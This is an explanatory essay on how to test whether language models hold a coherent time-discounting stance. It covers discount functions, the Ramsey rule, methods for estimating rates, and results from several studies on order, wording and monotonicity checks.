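# Testing whether a language model holds a coherent intertemporal stance

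## What discounting is, and what coherence would require of a language model

Intertemporal choice means weighing benefits and drawbacks that occur at different times. Examples include saving for retirement, taking a preventive drug, replacing an old boiler and cutting carbon emissions. Most people prefer to have good things sooner, so they give later outcomes less weight, which economists call discounting. The discount rate is how fast an outcome's weight falls per unit of time, so a higher rate means less patience.

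People now bring such choices to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A user might ask whether to take a pension as a lump sum, or whether a town should pay for a sea wall. Any answer gives some weight to the later outcome, so a reader can infer a discount rate from it. The rates inferred from many such answers may or may not fit together. If they do, the model has an intertemporal stance, meaning a rule for how much an outcome counts depending on when it occurs. The rule must be stable enough to predict new choices. Anyone who calls a model short-sighted based on one answer assumes it has such a rule.

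### The basic choice

The standard task offers a choice between a smaller, sooner amount, such as $100 today, and a larger, later one, such as $120 in a year. In *Time Preference*, Cheung (2024) writes the general case as a choice between x at date t and a larger amount y at date t + τ, where τ is the extra wait. The experimenter varies the amounts and dates to find where the person switches from one option to the other. The later amount at which they switch is their indifference point. For someone who refuses $105 and $110 but accepts $120, it is between $110 and $120. If it is exactly $120, the implied discount rate is 20 percent a year, because 100 = 120 / (1 + 0.20).

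*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same set-up for language models. Each option's value is its reward multiplied by a weight that depends on the delay, and the chooser takes the option with the higher value. That weight is the discount function, D(t), which is how much an outcome at delay t counts relative to the same outcome now.

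### Three discount functions

The exponential function is D(t) = 1 / (1 + ρ)^t, where ρ is the discount rate and stays the same for every year of delay. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, trace its dominance to a five-page 1937 article by the economist Paul Samuelson, who called its central assumption "completely arbitrary". They attribute its popularity to its simplicity and its resemblance to the compound interest formula. Under this function, delaying both options by the same interval never changes which one is preferred, a property that matters for the tests.

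The hyperbolic function is D(t) = 1 / (1 + kt), where k sets the steepness. The discount rate at delay t is k / (1 + kt), which shrinks as t grows, so a hyperbolic chooser is impatient about the next month but fairly patient about the next decade. Psychologists favour this function because it resembles how people choose. In a 1981 study described by Frederick and colleagues, Richard Thaler asked people what later sum would be as good to them as $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years, which imply annual rates of 345, 120 and 19 percent. The evidence that rates decline is weaker over long horizons. When Frederick and colleagues compared estimates across studies and excluded those with average horizons of a year or less, the decline disappeared.

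The quasi-hyperbolic, or beta-delta, function gives an immediate outcome its full weight, D(0) = 1, and gives a later outcome, t years away, the weight D(t) = βδ^t. The yearly discount factor is δ, and β is a one-off penalty for any delay. When β = 1, the function is exponential. *Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018) reports that typical estimates put β well below 1 and δ close to 1.

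The table shows what $100 is worth today under each function. The parameters are illustrative, chosen so that all three functions discount a one-year delay by nearly the same amount.

| Function | Parameters | $100 in 1 year | $100 in 10 years | $100 in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | ρ = 0.10 | $90.91 | $38.55 | $0.85 |
| Hyperbolic | k = 0.10 | $90.91 | $50.00 | $16.67 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | β = 0.92, δ = 0.99 | $91.08 | $83.20 | $55.66 |

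A tester who asked only about next year could not tell these three choosers apart. At a delay of fifty years, one values the $100 about 65 times as highly as another. Unless the tester also knows the shape of the discount function, they can therefore predict very little about how a model will weigh pensions or sea levels from a rate measured on short delays. Rios-Sialer and colleagues treat it as an open question whether the hyperbolic form that researchers usually fit to humans also fits language models.

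### Why the future gets less weight

All of this describes how steeply a chooser discounts but doesn't explain why. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, and "time preference" only for the preference for immediate utility over delayed utility. Four reasons for discounting come up often.

Pure time preference means discounting wellbeing only because it comes later. A person with this preference thinks that curing a headache next year is worth less than curing one this year, even if the sufferer and the pain are the same.

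Expected growth is a reason to discount future money because money has diminishing returns. An extra $100 does more for a household on $20,000 a year than for one on $80,000, so if people will be richer in fifty years, an extra dollar will do less for them than it does for people now. This argument discounts only the money and still counts future people's wellbeing in full.

Risk lowers the value of a promised outcome because the outcome may never arrive. A promise with a 2 percent chance of failing each year has about a 36 percent chance of surviving fifty years, so even a perfectly patient person would value it at about 36 cents on the dollar. It is hard to keep risk out of experiments. Frederick and colleagues report a Dutch study in which 82 percent of respondents took 100 florins now over 110 florins in a month. When both payments had only a 50 percent chance of arriving, the share fell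 to 39 percent. Much of what looked like impatience in the original question may have been a preference for certainty.

The interest rate is a reason to discount money and other things people can trade. Ericson and Laibson credit this point to the Cambridge philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey, who made it in 1928. If someone can borrow and lend freely at 4 percent, $100 now is equivalent to $104 in a year. That person should therefore choose $100 now over $103 in a year, but $105 in a year over $100 now, however patient they are. In theory, then, choices about money reveal the market rate, not time preference. In practice, the rates implied by people's choices are far above market rates, so people must also be responding to something else.

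Several of these reasons can affect a single answer. In one study that Frederick and colleagues critique, respondents imagined that a "financially solid" institute was temporarily short of funds and would pay them later. Their answers implied annual discount rates of 9 to 60 percent. But the respondents had also experienced three-digit inflation, could have earned interest, and had some cause to doubt the institute. Frederick and colleagues conclude that such factors might explain the responses entirely, without any pure time preference.

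### The Ramsey rule

For public decisions economists usually put two of these reasons, pure time preference and growth, into one equation:

r = δ + η × g

The discount rate on consumption (the goods and services people enjoy) is r, the yearly return that a project must beat to be worth the sacrifice today. The rate of pure time preference is δ. In the beta-delta function, the same letter stands for a discount factor instead. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With η = 1, someone who consumes twice as much gets half as much good from an extra dollar, and with η = 2, a quarter as much.

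Kelleher (2024), in *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change*, separates two uses of this equation. The first is as a formula for the discount rate, which applies to any path the economy might take, given a standard way of adding up wellbeing. The second is as the Ramsey rule proper, where r is the economy's actual rate of return and the equality holds only along the best path. Anyone who wants to infer δ from observed interest rates must therefore also assume that society is already investing the right amount.

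Greaves's *Discounting for climate change* gives the figures behind the best-known dispute over these inputs. Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics used δ = 0.1 percent, η = 1 and g = 1.3 percent, which gives r = 1.4 percent. William Nordhaus in 2008 used δ = 1 percent, η = 2 and g = 2 percent, which gives r = 5 percent. With continuous discounting, $100 of damage a century from now counts for about $25 today at Stern's rate and about 67 cents at Nordhaus's.

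Pure time preference accounts for only 0.9 of the 3.6 percentage points between the two rates, and η and g account for the rest, so the disagreement is only partly about whether future people matter. A French government report of 2005 set δ at zero and still arrived at 4 percent for horizons under thirty years. If a language model's answers imply a rate of 4 percent, they might therefore reflect full weight on future wellbeing, or a heavy discount on it combined with low expected growth, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

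### High rates, low rates and coherent ones

A high discount rate can be coherent. Someone who discounted every sum at 40 percent a year, whatever the wording or date, would be very impatient but predictable. According to Cheung, constant, exponential impatience predicts people's near-sighted choices in general, but not temptation or changes of mind. A high rate can also be reasonable, for example when the chooser has expensive debt or the payer is unreliable. Even a rate that declines with delay can be coherent. Ericson and Laibson point out that a patient chooser who is unsure how risky a promise is will show a declining rate, because each year without a default suggests that the risk was low all along, but will never want to undo an earlier plan.

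The soundness of a low rate also depends on the argument for it. The case for setting pure time preference at zero rests on impartiality, and many philosophers and economists find it compelling. But Greaves reports a calculation by the economist Kenneth Arrow in which, under plausible-looking conditions, a zero rate would require the present generation to save more than two thirds of its income for people who will be richer. Some economists respond by changing η or the assumed rate of technical progress.

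A language model can also have a low discount rate and still choose incoherently. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave language models a standard human questionnaire on delayed rewards and found values of k below 0.005 per day, against about 0.013 for human controls, which made the models several times more patient than people on that measure. The researchers then gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, 960 investment prompts that offered $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years. Some prompts set a deadline of one to five years, which only the six-month option could meet. On these prompts, the model chose the ten-year option in 47 to 53 percent of cases, and its choice depended on the order of the options. Without a deadline, its preference had been stable when the order changed.

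Several larger models, among them Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, chose coherently in 95 to 100 percent of cases. The smaller Claude models also scored in that range, but they used a crude either-or heuristic that broke down at longer horizons. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied the delay and the premium for waiting, with later rewards of roughly $25, $55 and $85. For most of the models it tested, including several that reason at length before answering, the fitted choices did not vary with the premium and delay as any normal discount function requires. It makes little sense to call a model patient or impatient if its choices lack this pattern.

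### Four different questions about the same $100

A tester has to decide which of a model's answers should agree before testing whether they do. The same sums and dates can appear in at least four kinds of request.

"Which would you take: $100 today or $120 in a year?" calls for the model's own choice. The question is odd because most of the ordinary reasons for discounting don't apply to a chatbot, which has no savings account, rising income or groceries to buy. Its answer may reflect a general leaning toward sooner or later outcomes, or it may follow the pattern of human answers in its training text.

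A user who asks "My employer has offered me $100 today or $120 in a year; which should I take?" wants advice, so the model should use the user's discount rate. Someone with credit card debt at 25 percent should take the money now, because paying off $100 of that debt today saves $125 next year. Someone debt-free with savings at 4 percent should wait. A model that gives these two users opposite answers has applied the same principle correctly to both, but a tester who pooled the answers would see a contradiction.

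The question "Should the government spend $100 today to prevent $120 of flood damage next year?" calls for a social judgement. The costs and benefits may fall on different people, and the relevant rate is the social discount rate. The Ramsey rule is the usual starting point for setting it. The answer is yes at either 1.4 or 5 percent, regardless of what any individual taxpayer would do with $100.

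A model given the prompt "Answer as a typical survey respondent would: $100 today or $120 in a year?" is being asked to imitate people, so it succeeds by matching their answers, including their irregularities. Thaler's median respondent wanted $50 in a year in place of $15 today, so a faithful imitation of that group would turn down the $120. A discount rate estimated from such answers measures the model's picture of human behaviour, and it would be a mistake to use it to criticise the model's advice.

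Experimenters do not always separate asking a model for its own choice from asking it to answer as a human subject would. The neutral instruction in *Sparks of Rationality* directs the model to choose one option, "weighing the payoff of waiting against the time you must wait". This appears to ask for the model's own choice, but the wording also allows it to answer as a human subject would. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating the two, because it compares models' choices under different assigned identities and places with their choices as AI decision makers. It reports that the models that reasoned correctly about time adopted a future orientation for themselves. Reasoning-focused models such as DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini also moved toward later options under future-oriented prompts,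 but only partly adapted their choices to the identity or the place. No published work appears to compare a model's own choice directly with its advice on the same pair of options.

A model could therefore show four different rates across these requests and be entirely coherent. Within any one of them, with the circumstances held fixed, a coherent stance has to pass these checks:

- Waiting becomes more attractive as the later sum grows and less attractive as the delay lengthens, so that a tester can recover a rate at all.
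- The answer stays the same when the tester lists the two options in the opposite order or changes the answer format.
- The answer stays the same when the tester describes the same choice in different words.
- The same choice, with the same delays counted from the moment of choosing, gets the same answer whatever the calendar date.
- A chooser who plans today for a later date still prefers that plan when the date arrives, unless something relevant has come to light.
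- The rate does not swing between small and large sums, or between gains and losses, without a reason that would justify the difference.
- Rates for money, lives and climate damages differ only where the reasons for discounting them differ.
- The answer does not drift toward what the user appears to want when the user has given no reason for it to change.

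## Recovering a discount rate from a model's answers

A single answer reveals little about a model's discount rate. If a model chooses $120 in a year over $100 today, its rate on that question is below 20 percent, but it could be 19 percent or 2 percent. Searching for the indifference point narrows the range only if the answers change in an orderly way, and some models' answers don't.

### From choices to an indifference point

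Most tests use forced choice, in which the model must name one of two options. Language models produce text with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. The tester therefore repeats each question and records how often the model chooses to wait. Suppose a model chooses 20 times between $100 today and each of five sums in a year (the numbers are invented):

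| Sum in one year | Runs in which the model waits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| $102 | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| $104 | 2 of 20 | 10% |
| $106 | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| $108 | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| $110 | 19 of 20 | 95% |

Somewhere between $106 and $108, the model becomes more likely to wait than not. To locate the point more exactly, the tester fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

P(wait) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(X − X*)))

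Here X is the later sum, X* is the indifference point (the later sum at which the model waits half the time), and s describes how abruptly the model switches to waiting. For these answers X* is about $106.70, which implies a discount rate of 6.7 percent a year.

The abruptness of the switch also matters. Another model might wait 45 percent of the time at $102 and 55 percent of the time at $111. It would have almost the same indifference point, and so the same 6.7 percent rate, even though its answers are barely better than coin flips. Reporting only the rate would hide this difference between the two models.

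The answer letter also doesn't show how the model arrived at it. *Sparks of Rationality* prints Qwen3-4B's written reasoning for a question with three possible answers: receiving $20, receiving $30, or "Indifferent". The reasoning went back and forth over whether an AI can receive money at all and settled on "Indifferent", yet the model then answered that it preferred the $30. One example doesn't support a general claim, but a tester who recorded only the final letter would have counted this one as a preference for more money.

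### The questionnaire formula

Repeating every question is expensive, and psychologists who study people often use a short fixed list instead. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave language models one of the best known, the 27-item Monetary Choice Questionnaire developed by the psychologist Kris Kirby. Its scoring assumes the hyperbolic function, D(t) = 1 / (1 + kt), with the delay in days. At the indifference point, the sooner sum equals the later sum multiplied by that weight, and rearranging gives:

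k = (later / sooner − 1) / days

One item offers $31 now or $85 in 7 days. Since 85 / 31 is about 2.74, the k at which someone would be indifferent is 1.74 / 7, or about 0.25 per day. Taking the $31 implies a k above 0.25, and waiting implies a k below it. The scorer does this for all 27 items and finds the k that is consistent with the most answers.

The list can only measure rates within the range of its items. Suppose a chooser turned down $620 in a week, 20 times the sum on offer today. Their k would be above (20 − 1) / 7, or about 2.7. But the $85 item is among the steepest on the list, so someone with a k of 0.3 and someone with a k of 3 would give the same 27 answers.

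Under the hyperbolic function, a reward loses half its value after 1/k days, so the models' lower k on this questionnaire means that their rewards lose value more slowly. The half-value point is about 77 days for people and more than 200 days for the models. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also found that reasoning in writing before answering made a 4-billion-parameter model more biased toward the present and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. A rate measured in either model without written reasoning would therefore be wrong for a user who asks it to think the question through, and a tester could not use the change in one model to correct the rate for the other.

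### More money should help and more delay should hurt

All of these calculations assume monotonicity, the first check on the previous section's list. Increasing the later sum must never make the model less likely to choose it, and lengthening the delay must never make the model more likely to choose it. The exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic functions all have this property, so none of them can fit a model that lacks it, whatever the discount rate.

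An early study, *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Preferences?* (Ali Goli and Amandeep Singh, 2024), used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as stand-ins for survey respondents. GPT-3.5 had a lexicographic preference for earlier rewards, meaning that it compared the dates first and the amounts hardly mattered. No later sum was large enough to make it wait, so it had no indifference point from which to calculate a discount rate. GPT-4 did trade money against time, but less patiently than people do. Both models were more patient in German and Mandarin, which mark the future less strongly than English does.

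In the same year, *LLM economicus?*, by Jillian Ross, Yoon Kim and Andrew Lo, compared models with people on several kinds of economic choice, including choices over time. The study checked the models' answers for monotonicity before interpreting them, and concluded that the models did not behave quite like either people or the rational agents of economics textbooks. The models in both studies are long out of date, but the failure that Goli and Singh found is still worth checking for, because a careless fit will produce a discount rate even for a model that chooses lexicographically.

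*Sparks of Rationality* has a more general test, because it varies the delay and the reward for waiting together. Let d be the delay between the two payments and r the premium, which is the later sum divided by the sooner one, minus 1. The researchers fitted this surface to each model's choices:

P(wait) = σ(b₀ + b_d × d + b_p × r)

The function σ is the same S-shaped curve as before, and the three b's are numbers that the fit estimates. For a normal discounter b_p is positive and b_d is negative. The model is indifferent where the expression in brackets equals zero:

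r = −b₀ / b_p − (b_d / b_p) × d

When b₀ is zero and the sooner payment is immediate, this is Kirby's formula again, with k = −b_d / b_p. When b₀ isn't zero, the required premium also includes a fixed amount that doesn't depend on the length of the wait. For example, if b₀ = −1, b_p = 5 and b_d = −0.01 per day, the required premium is 26 percent for a 30-day wait and 38 percent for a 90-day wait.

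If only the sign of b_d changes, the chooser needs a 14 percent premium to wait 30 days but just 2 percent to wait 90. *Sparks of Rationality* found that Qwen3-4B, with written reasoning switched on, also needed smaller premiums for longer delays. The larger Qwen3-8B needed higher premiums for longer delays, as expected, but hardly discounted over short ones. Most models in the study failed to respond to premium and delay as a discount function requires.

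This is surprising because reasoning made models more coherent in the rest of the study. Models that reasoned before answering complied more often than those that didn't with four standard axioms of rational choice, such as transitivity (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C). But none of these axioms concerns time. Someone who prefers $150 in five years to $150 in one year can still have perfectly transitive preferences, so monotonicity in delay needs a separate test even when a model does well on general tests of rationality.

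### Why asking for one switching row hides inconsistency

Testers can save effort by showing the model the whole list of choices at once. The list might have ten rows, each offering $100 today or a larger sum in a year, with the later sum rising from row to row. The tester then asks at which row the model would start choosing to wait, and the answer always yields a single discount rate.

Asking a model for its switching row assumes that the model switches only once. Suppose that, when asked about each row separately, a model would take the money now at $105, wait at $110, take the money now at $115, and wait at $120 and above. Its choice switches three times, and no discount rate fits all of its answers. If the tester asks the same model for its switching row, it has to name one. It might name $110, and the tester would record a rate of 10 percent.

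Asking a model only for the row where it switches from "now" to "later" hides inconsistency that separate questions can reveal. Ten separate questions with two options each have 1,024 possible patterns of answers, and only 11 are consistent with a single switch, including the two in which the model always or never waits. A model that answered at random would produce one of those 11 about 1 percent of the time, so the separate questions would nearly always expose it. If it named a switching row at random instead, it would look consistent every time.

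*Sparks of Rationality* uses the stricter approach in one of its axiom tests, although the choices involve chance rather than delay. The model chooses between a sure $20 and a gamble that pays either $30 or $10. The researchers raise the probability of the $30 from 0 to 100 percent in five-point steps and ask about each step separately. A coherent chooser should switch once, and the score falls if the model switches back and forth. The same design works for delayed payments.

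Fitting a logistic curve can also hide reversals. The curve only rises or only falls, so the fit will give an indifference point even when the answers switch back and forth. The tester needs to look at the raw choices or at how far the answers lie from the curve.

### Fitting a curve across delays

To find the shape of the discount function, the tester needs indifference points at several delays. Suppose a model is indifferent between $1,000 now, $1,100 in one year, and $1,500 in five years. Its discount weights are then 1,000 / 1,100 = 0.909 at one year and 1,000 / 1,500 = 0.667 at five.

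A hyperbolic function with k = 0.10 per year passes through both points exactly, but no exponential function does. An exponential rate of 10 percent matches the first point but gives a weight of 0.621 at five years, which is too low. A rate of 8.4 percent matches the second but gives 0.922 at one year, which is too high. These gaps are small enough that a little noise in the answers could explain them, so two delays are too few to determine whether the discounting is hyperbolic or exponential.

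Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this on a larger scale. Each model chose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. The offers below $1,000 are a useful check, since nobody who discounts the future would wait for $500 instead of taking $1,000 today. The researchers fitted a logistic curve at each delay to find the indifference point. They converted these points into weights and fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic function to them. They judged each function by its mean absolute error, the average distance between the function and the measured weights.

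For GPT-4o, the hyperbolic function fit the measured weights closely and the exponential function fit them poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved and the exponential fit worsened as scores rose on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam used to measure general capability.

Mazeika and colleagues excluded from their main analysis any model whose answers did not produce a consistent discount curve. That is reasonable if the aim is to compare the shapes of curves, because inconsistent answers have no meaningful shape to compare. But it means the result supports only the claim that, among models with a recoverable curve, the more capable ones look more hyperbolic. The excluded models might have counted against the broader claim that language models in general discount hyperbolically.

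I would also be cautious about another of the paper's inferences.

The weight a hyperbolic chooser gives the future depends on k as well as on the shape of the curve, so the shape alone doesn't support Mazeika and colleagues' conclusion that larger models give considerable weight to the future. A hyperbolic chooser with k = 1 per month gives an outcome five years away a weight of 1/61, or less than 2 percent, while an exponential chooser who discounts at 1 percent a month gives it 55 percent. A hyperbolic fit does raise the question of whether a model would stick to its plans, which needs a separate test.

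### Does the one-year rate predict the five-year choice?

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) measured both the discount rate and the consistency of the answers. They told each model that it was choosing for a user between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. At one year, the later sum rose from $101 to $120 in steps of a dollar, and at five years from $111 to $250. They asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options in half of the runs. They tested 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025.

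Each candidate interest rate implies a cut-off for the later payment. A perfectly consistent chooser with that rate always takes the $100 when the later payment is below the cut-off and always waits when it is above. The model's implied rate is the one that gives the smallest average gap between this chooser's answers and the model's, and the reliability score is 1 minus that gap.

For the invented answers in the first table, a consistent chooser with a cut-off between $106 and $108 would wait 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100 percent of the time. The gaps between these rates and the model's are 0, 0.10, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.05, which average 0.17, so the reliability score is 0.83. A model that flipped a coin would score about 0.5, so scores should be compared with 0.5 rather than zero. A high score doesn't prove that a model weighs money against time, because a lexicographic chooser that always took the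 $100 would match a consistent chooser with a very high interest rate and score close to 1.

Fish and colleagues guard against this with a separate competency test. They tell the model which interest rate the user wants it to apply, and check whether it chooses correctly when the later sum is close to the cut-off. The 15 models that took this test scored between 0.94 and 1.00, so they could do the arithmetic when they knew the rate.

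With all four horizons combined, reliability was 0.80 or higher for every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro, and newer models tended to score higher. Fish and colleagues conclude that the models have coherent intertemporal preferences. The results for each horizon make that conclusion more convincing for some models than for others. Reliability scores are in brackets:

| Model | Rate at 1 month | Rate at 1 year | Rate at 5 years |
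|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4% (0.99) | 4.7% (0.97) | 4.9% (0.99) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.8% (0.95) | 5.3% (0.96) | 5.5% (0.92) |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% (0.95) | 5.1% (0.95) | 5.8% (0.97) |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% (0.94) | 5.7% (0.87) | 6.0% (0.87) |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 6.6% (0.89) | 4.4% (0.88) | 6.9% (0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% (0.90) | 12.0% (0.89) | 9.0% (0.93) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.6% (0.96) | 5.7% (0.94) | 9.0% (0.88) |

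For half of the 16 models, the one-year and five-year rates differ by a percentage point or less. For six others, they differ by more than two points. Compounding magnifies these differences over five years. With continuous compounding, GPT-5's one-year rate implies that it would be indifferent between $100 now and about $126 in five years, while its measured five-year rate implies about $128. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the corresponding amounts are $133 and $157. Its one-year rate therefore implies that it would wait five years for $145, but it would usually take the $100 now.

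Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.99 on the competency test, so poor arithmetic is an unlikely explanation. The settings may have contributed, because Fish and colleagues ran the Claude models without extended thinking, while GPT-5 and the newer Gemini models reasoned before they answered. Most of the models that reasoned gave similar rates at both horizons, but Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rates differed by three points even though it reasoned, and GPT-4o's rates nearly matched without reasoning.

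Between one month and one year, the implied discount rate falls for 14 of the 16 models, as it would for a hyperbolic chooser. Between one year and five years, it rises for 12 of them, in some cases by only a few tenths of a point. None of the three standard discount functions produces a rate that falls and then rises.

Something other than incoherence could explain these rates. Fish and colleagues suggest that the one-month rates may be high because the models allow for the fixed trouble of waiting. At its one-month rate of 12.7 percent, GPT-4o would ask for about $101.06 in a month instead of $100 now. At its five-year rate of 6 percent, it would ask for $100.50, so a 56-cent charge for the inconvenience would account for the difference. Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave this kind of reason in one run when it refused $105 in a month, arguing that for most users the effort of keeping track of a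 future payment would outweigh the extra $5. The five-year rates might be higher than the one-year rates because a model compares a five-year offer with the return on shares and a one-year offer with a savings account. That would be sensible advice, but the published rates can't confirm that any model reasons this way.

*Utility Engineering* also tested GPT-4o and found that a hyperbolic function fitted its choices well. In *EconEvals*, the model's discount rate drops sharply after the first month and then stays near 6 percent, which looks more like a fixed cost of waiting added to a constant rate. The two experiments used different sums and prompts. Under the standard prompt in *Utility Engineering*, the model chooses which state of the world it would itself prefer, whereas in *EconEvals* it chooses for a user, so it could coherently answer the two differently.

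### Different instruments, different rates

The questionnaire results and the *EconEvals* results both seem to describe patient models, but the degree of patience differs greatly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report values of k three to eight times lower than the human figure of 0.013, or roughly 0.0016 to 0.0043 per day. At those values, $100 today is equivalent to between $130 and $179 in six months. Fish and colleagues measured annual rates of 3.8 to 12.4 percent at a six-month delay, which make $100 today equivalent to between $102 and $106.

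Part of this gap may arise because the two studies tested different models, but the questions also resemble different kinds of task. The questionnaire, with its irregular amounts and delays, resembles a psychology experiment, so a model may answer as people in such experiments do. A choice about a round $100 on behalf of a user resembles a finance problem, so a model may just compare the offer with a bank's interest rate. A model that did this on the questionnaire would choose to wait on nearly every item, which would give a k far below 0.0016.

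A tester could separate these explanations by giving both instruments to the same model, with the same instructions and the same delays. Until someone does that, a rate measured with one instrument is a poor guide to how a model will answer the other. To claim that the rate applies more broadly, a tester would have to estimate it from one set of questions and use it to predict the model's choices on a set that looks different.

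## Checks on wording, option order and answer format

The easiest prediction to test is that a model will give the same answer when only the presentation of a question changes. Reversing the order of the two options, or labelling them x and y instead of a and b, doesn't change the sums or dates. If the model's choice changes, it doesn't reflect a preference between the sooner and the later outcome, because the model was choosing by position or label.

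### Swapping the options

Order stability is the share of question pairs in which a model chooses the same option after the two options are swapped. In June 2026, Rios-Sialer and colleagues measured it on 30 models with their 960 investment prompts. Each prompt offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, which was $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000. Ninety-six of the prompts set no deadline, and half of those listed the six-month option first. The table shows how often five of the models chose the ten-year option on these 96 prompts.

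| Model | Six-month option first | Ten-year option first | Both orders pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% | 88% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% | 96% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly picked whichever option came second. It did so every time the six-month option came first, and 77 percent of the time when the ten-year option came first. It therefore chose the ten-year option 100 percent of the time in one order and 23 percent in the other. The last column averages these to 62 percent, which looks like a mild preference for waiting. A model that always took the second option would average exactly 50 percent, so it would look balanced between present and future even though the delays had no effect on its choices.

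Randomness can't explain this pattern. If a model ignores the order and waits with probability p on each run, its answers to the two versions will agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below 50 percent. Haiku 4.5's answers agreed on only 23 percent of pairs. Claude Opus 4.7's agreed on 92 percent, and its disagreements are no more than chance would produce in a model that waits 94 percent of the time.

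Haiku 4.5 flipped on about 37 of the 48 pairs, more than we would expect if it used position only to break ties between options it found about equally good. A chooser who is nearly indifferent at $100,000 shouldn't also be nearly indifferent at $300,000 and $500,000, so tie-breaking could account for flips at only one of the three rewards, or 16 pairs.

Reversing the order in half of the runs, as Fish and colleagues did, is still good practice. If a model weighs money against time but leans slightly toward the first option, it will choose to wait too often in one order and too rarely in the other. These errors roughly cancel, so the estimated indifference point stays about right. When position decides everything, there is no indifference point to estimate. A tester should look at the two orders separately before averaging them, or this problem could be missed. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026)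 describes how utility models fitted to forced choices treat leftover inconsistency as random variation, which would make Haiku 4.5 seem almost indifferent between $20,000 and $500,000.

If a test presents the options in only one order, any order bias goes into the estimated discount rate. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) asked the open model Qwen3-32B to choose between one sum now and another after a delay, always putting the immediate sum first in the sentence. Averaged over delays from an hour to ten years, the delayed sum had to be about 2.7 times the immediate sum before the model chose to wait. Without results for the reversed order, nobody can tell how much of that ratio comes from impatience and how much from a preference for the first option.

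### Relabelling and rewording

Changing the labels from a and b to x and y tests whether a model favours a particular letter. Most of the 30 models passed almost perfectly when the prompt's deadline matched one of the delivery dates, six months or ten years. Several model families were less stable for deadlines of one to five years.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also described the scenario in eight ways, varying who was choosing (a head of household, an individual or a committee), how the model should explain its choice, and whether the prompt stressed trade-offs or long-term thinking. On the prompts without a deadline, the share of ten-year choices changed by more than 20 percentage points between descriptions for some models and barely changed for others.

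Some of that movement doesn't count against a model, because framing invariance requires the same answer only when the choice is the same. Asking for a brief justification instead of step-by-step reasoning doesn't change the investment, so a shift there is a failure. If the extra reasoning corrects a mistake, the failure is in the brief answer. But a committee could reasonably plan further ahead than an individual, and an instruction to think long-term is a request to give later outcomes more weight. The spread across all eight descriptions includes both kinds of shift, so it overstates how much wording alone matters.

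### A larger later reward

Raising only the later sum checks monotonicity again. (Raising both sums together would test for the magnitude effect.) GPT-5.4 chose the ten-year option on 62.5 percent of no-deadline prompts when that option paid $100,000, and on all of them when it paid $300,000 or $500,000. Claude Opus 4.7's rate rose from 81 to 100 percent. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's stayed above 93 percent throughout.

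Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that the size of the reward made little difference to most models, but the rewards they offered are too generous to support that. Choosing $100,000 over $20,000 paid nine and a half years earlier, in six months, earns about 18 percent a year. Waiting for the two larger rewards earns about 33 and 40 percent. Anyone with a discount rate below 18 percent should wait for all three, so a model that nearly always waits may be patient rather than insensitive to the size of the reward.

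At a rate of 5 percent, the indifference point would be about $32,000. Testing a series of sums between $20,000 and $100,000 would show whether the patient models respond to the size of the reward at all.

### Choosing under a deadline

The other 864 prompts included a deadline of between one month and fifty years and an instruction to select the option with "the greatest benefit for this time horizon". Rios-Sialer and colleagues call a choice coherent if the money can arrive by the deadline. They score coherence only for deadlines of one, two and five years, which only the six-month option can meet.

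"Coherence" in this experiment therefore means picking the option that can arrive in time. The experiment doesn't test dynamic consistency, which is whether a chooser still prefers an earlier plan when its date arrives, because the models never revisit a plan. The score also gives no information about a model's discount rate, since the deadline alone determines the right answer.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's order stability at these deadlines was only 0 to 6 percent, so position decided nearly every answer, and its score of 50 percent only looks like guessing. The description of the scenario also affected the score, which for most models rose with the committee version and the version that stressed trade-offs, and fell with the "personal choice" version.

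The original Qwen3-4B did worse, at 24 percent. It chose the ten-year option on 55 percent of prompts with a one-year deadline, 82 percent with two years and 92 percent with five. Some of these answers may be more sensible than the score suggests, because the instruction doesn't rule out selling the right to $500,000 in ten years before the money is due. At an interest rate of 5 percent, that right would be worth about $392,000 after five years, far more than the $20,000 alternative. This reading would also explain why the model chose the ten-year option more often as the deadline grew longer, but not why only 23 percent of its paired answers agreed at the one-year deadline.

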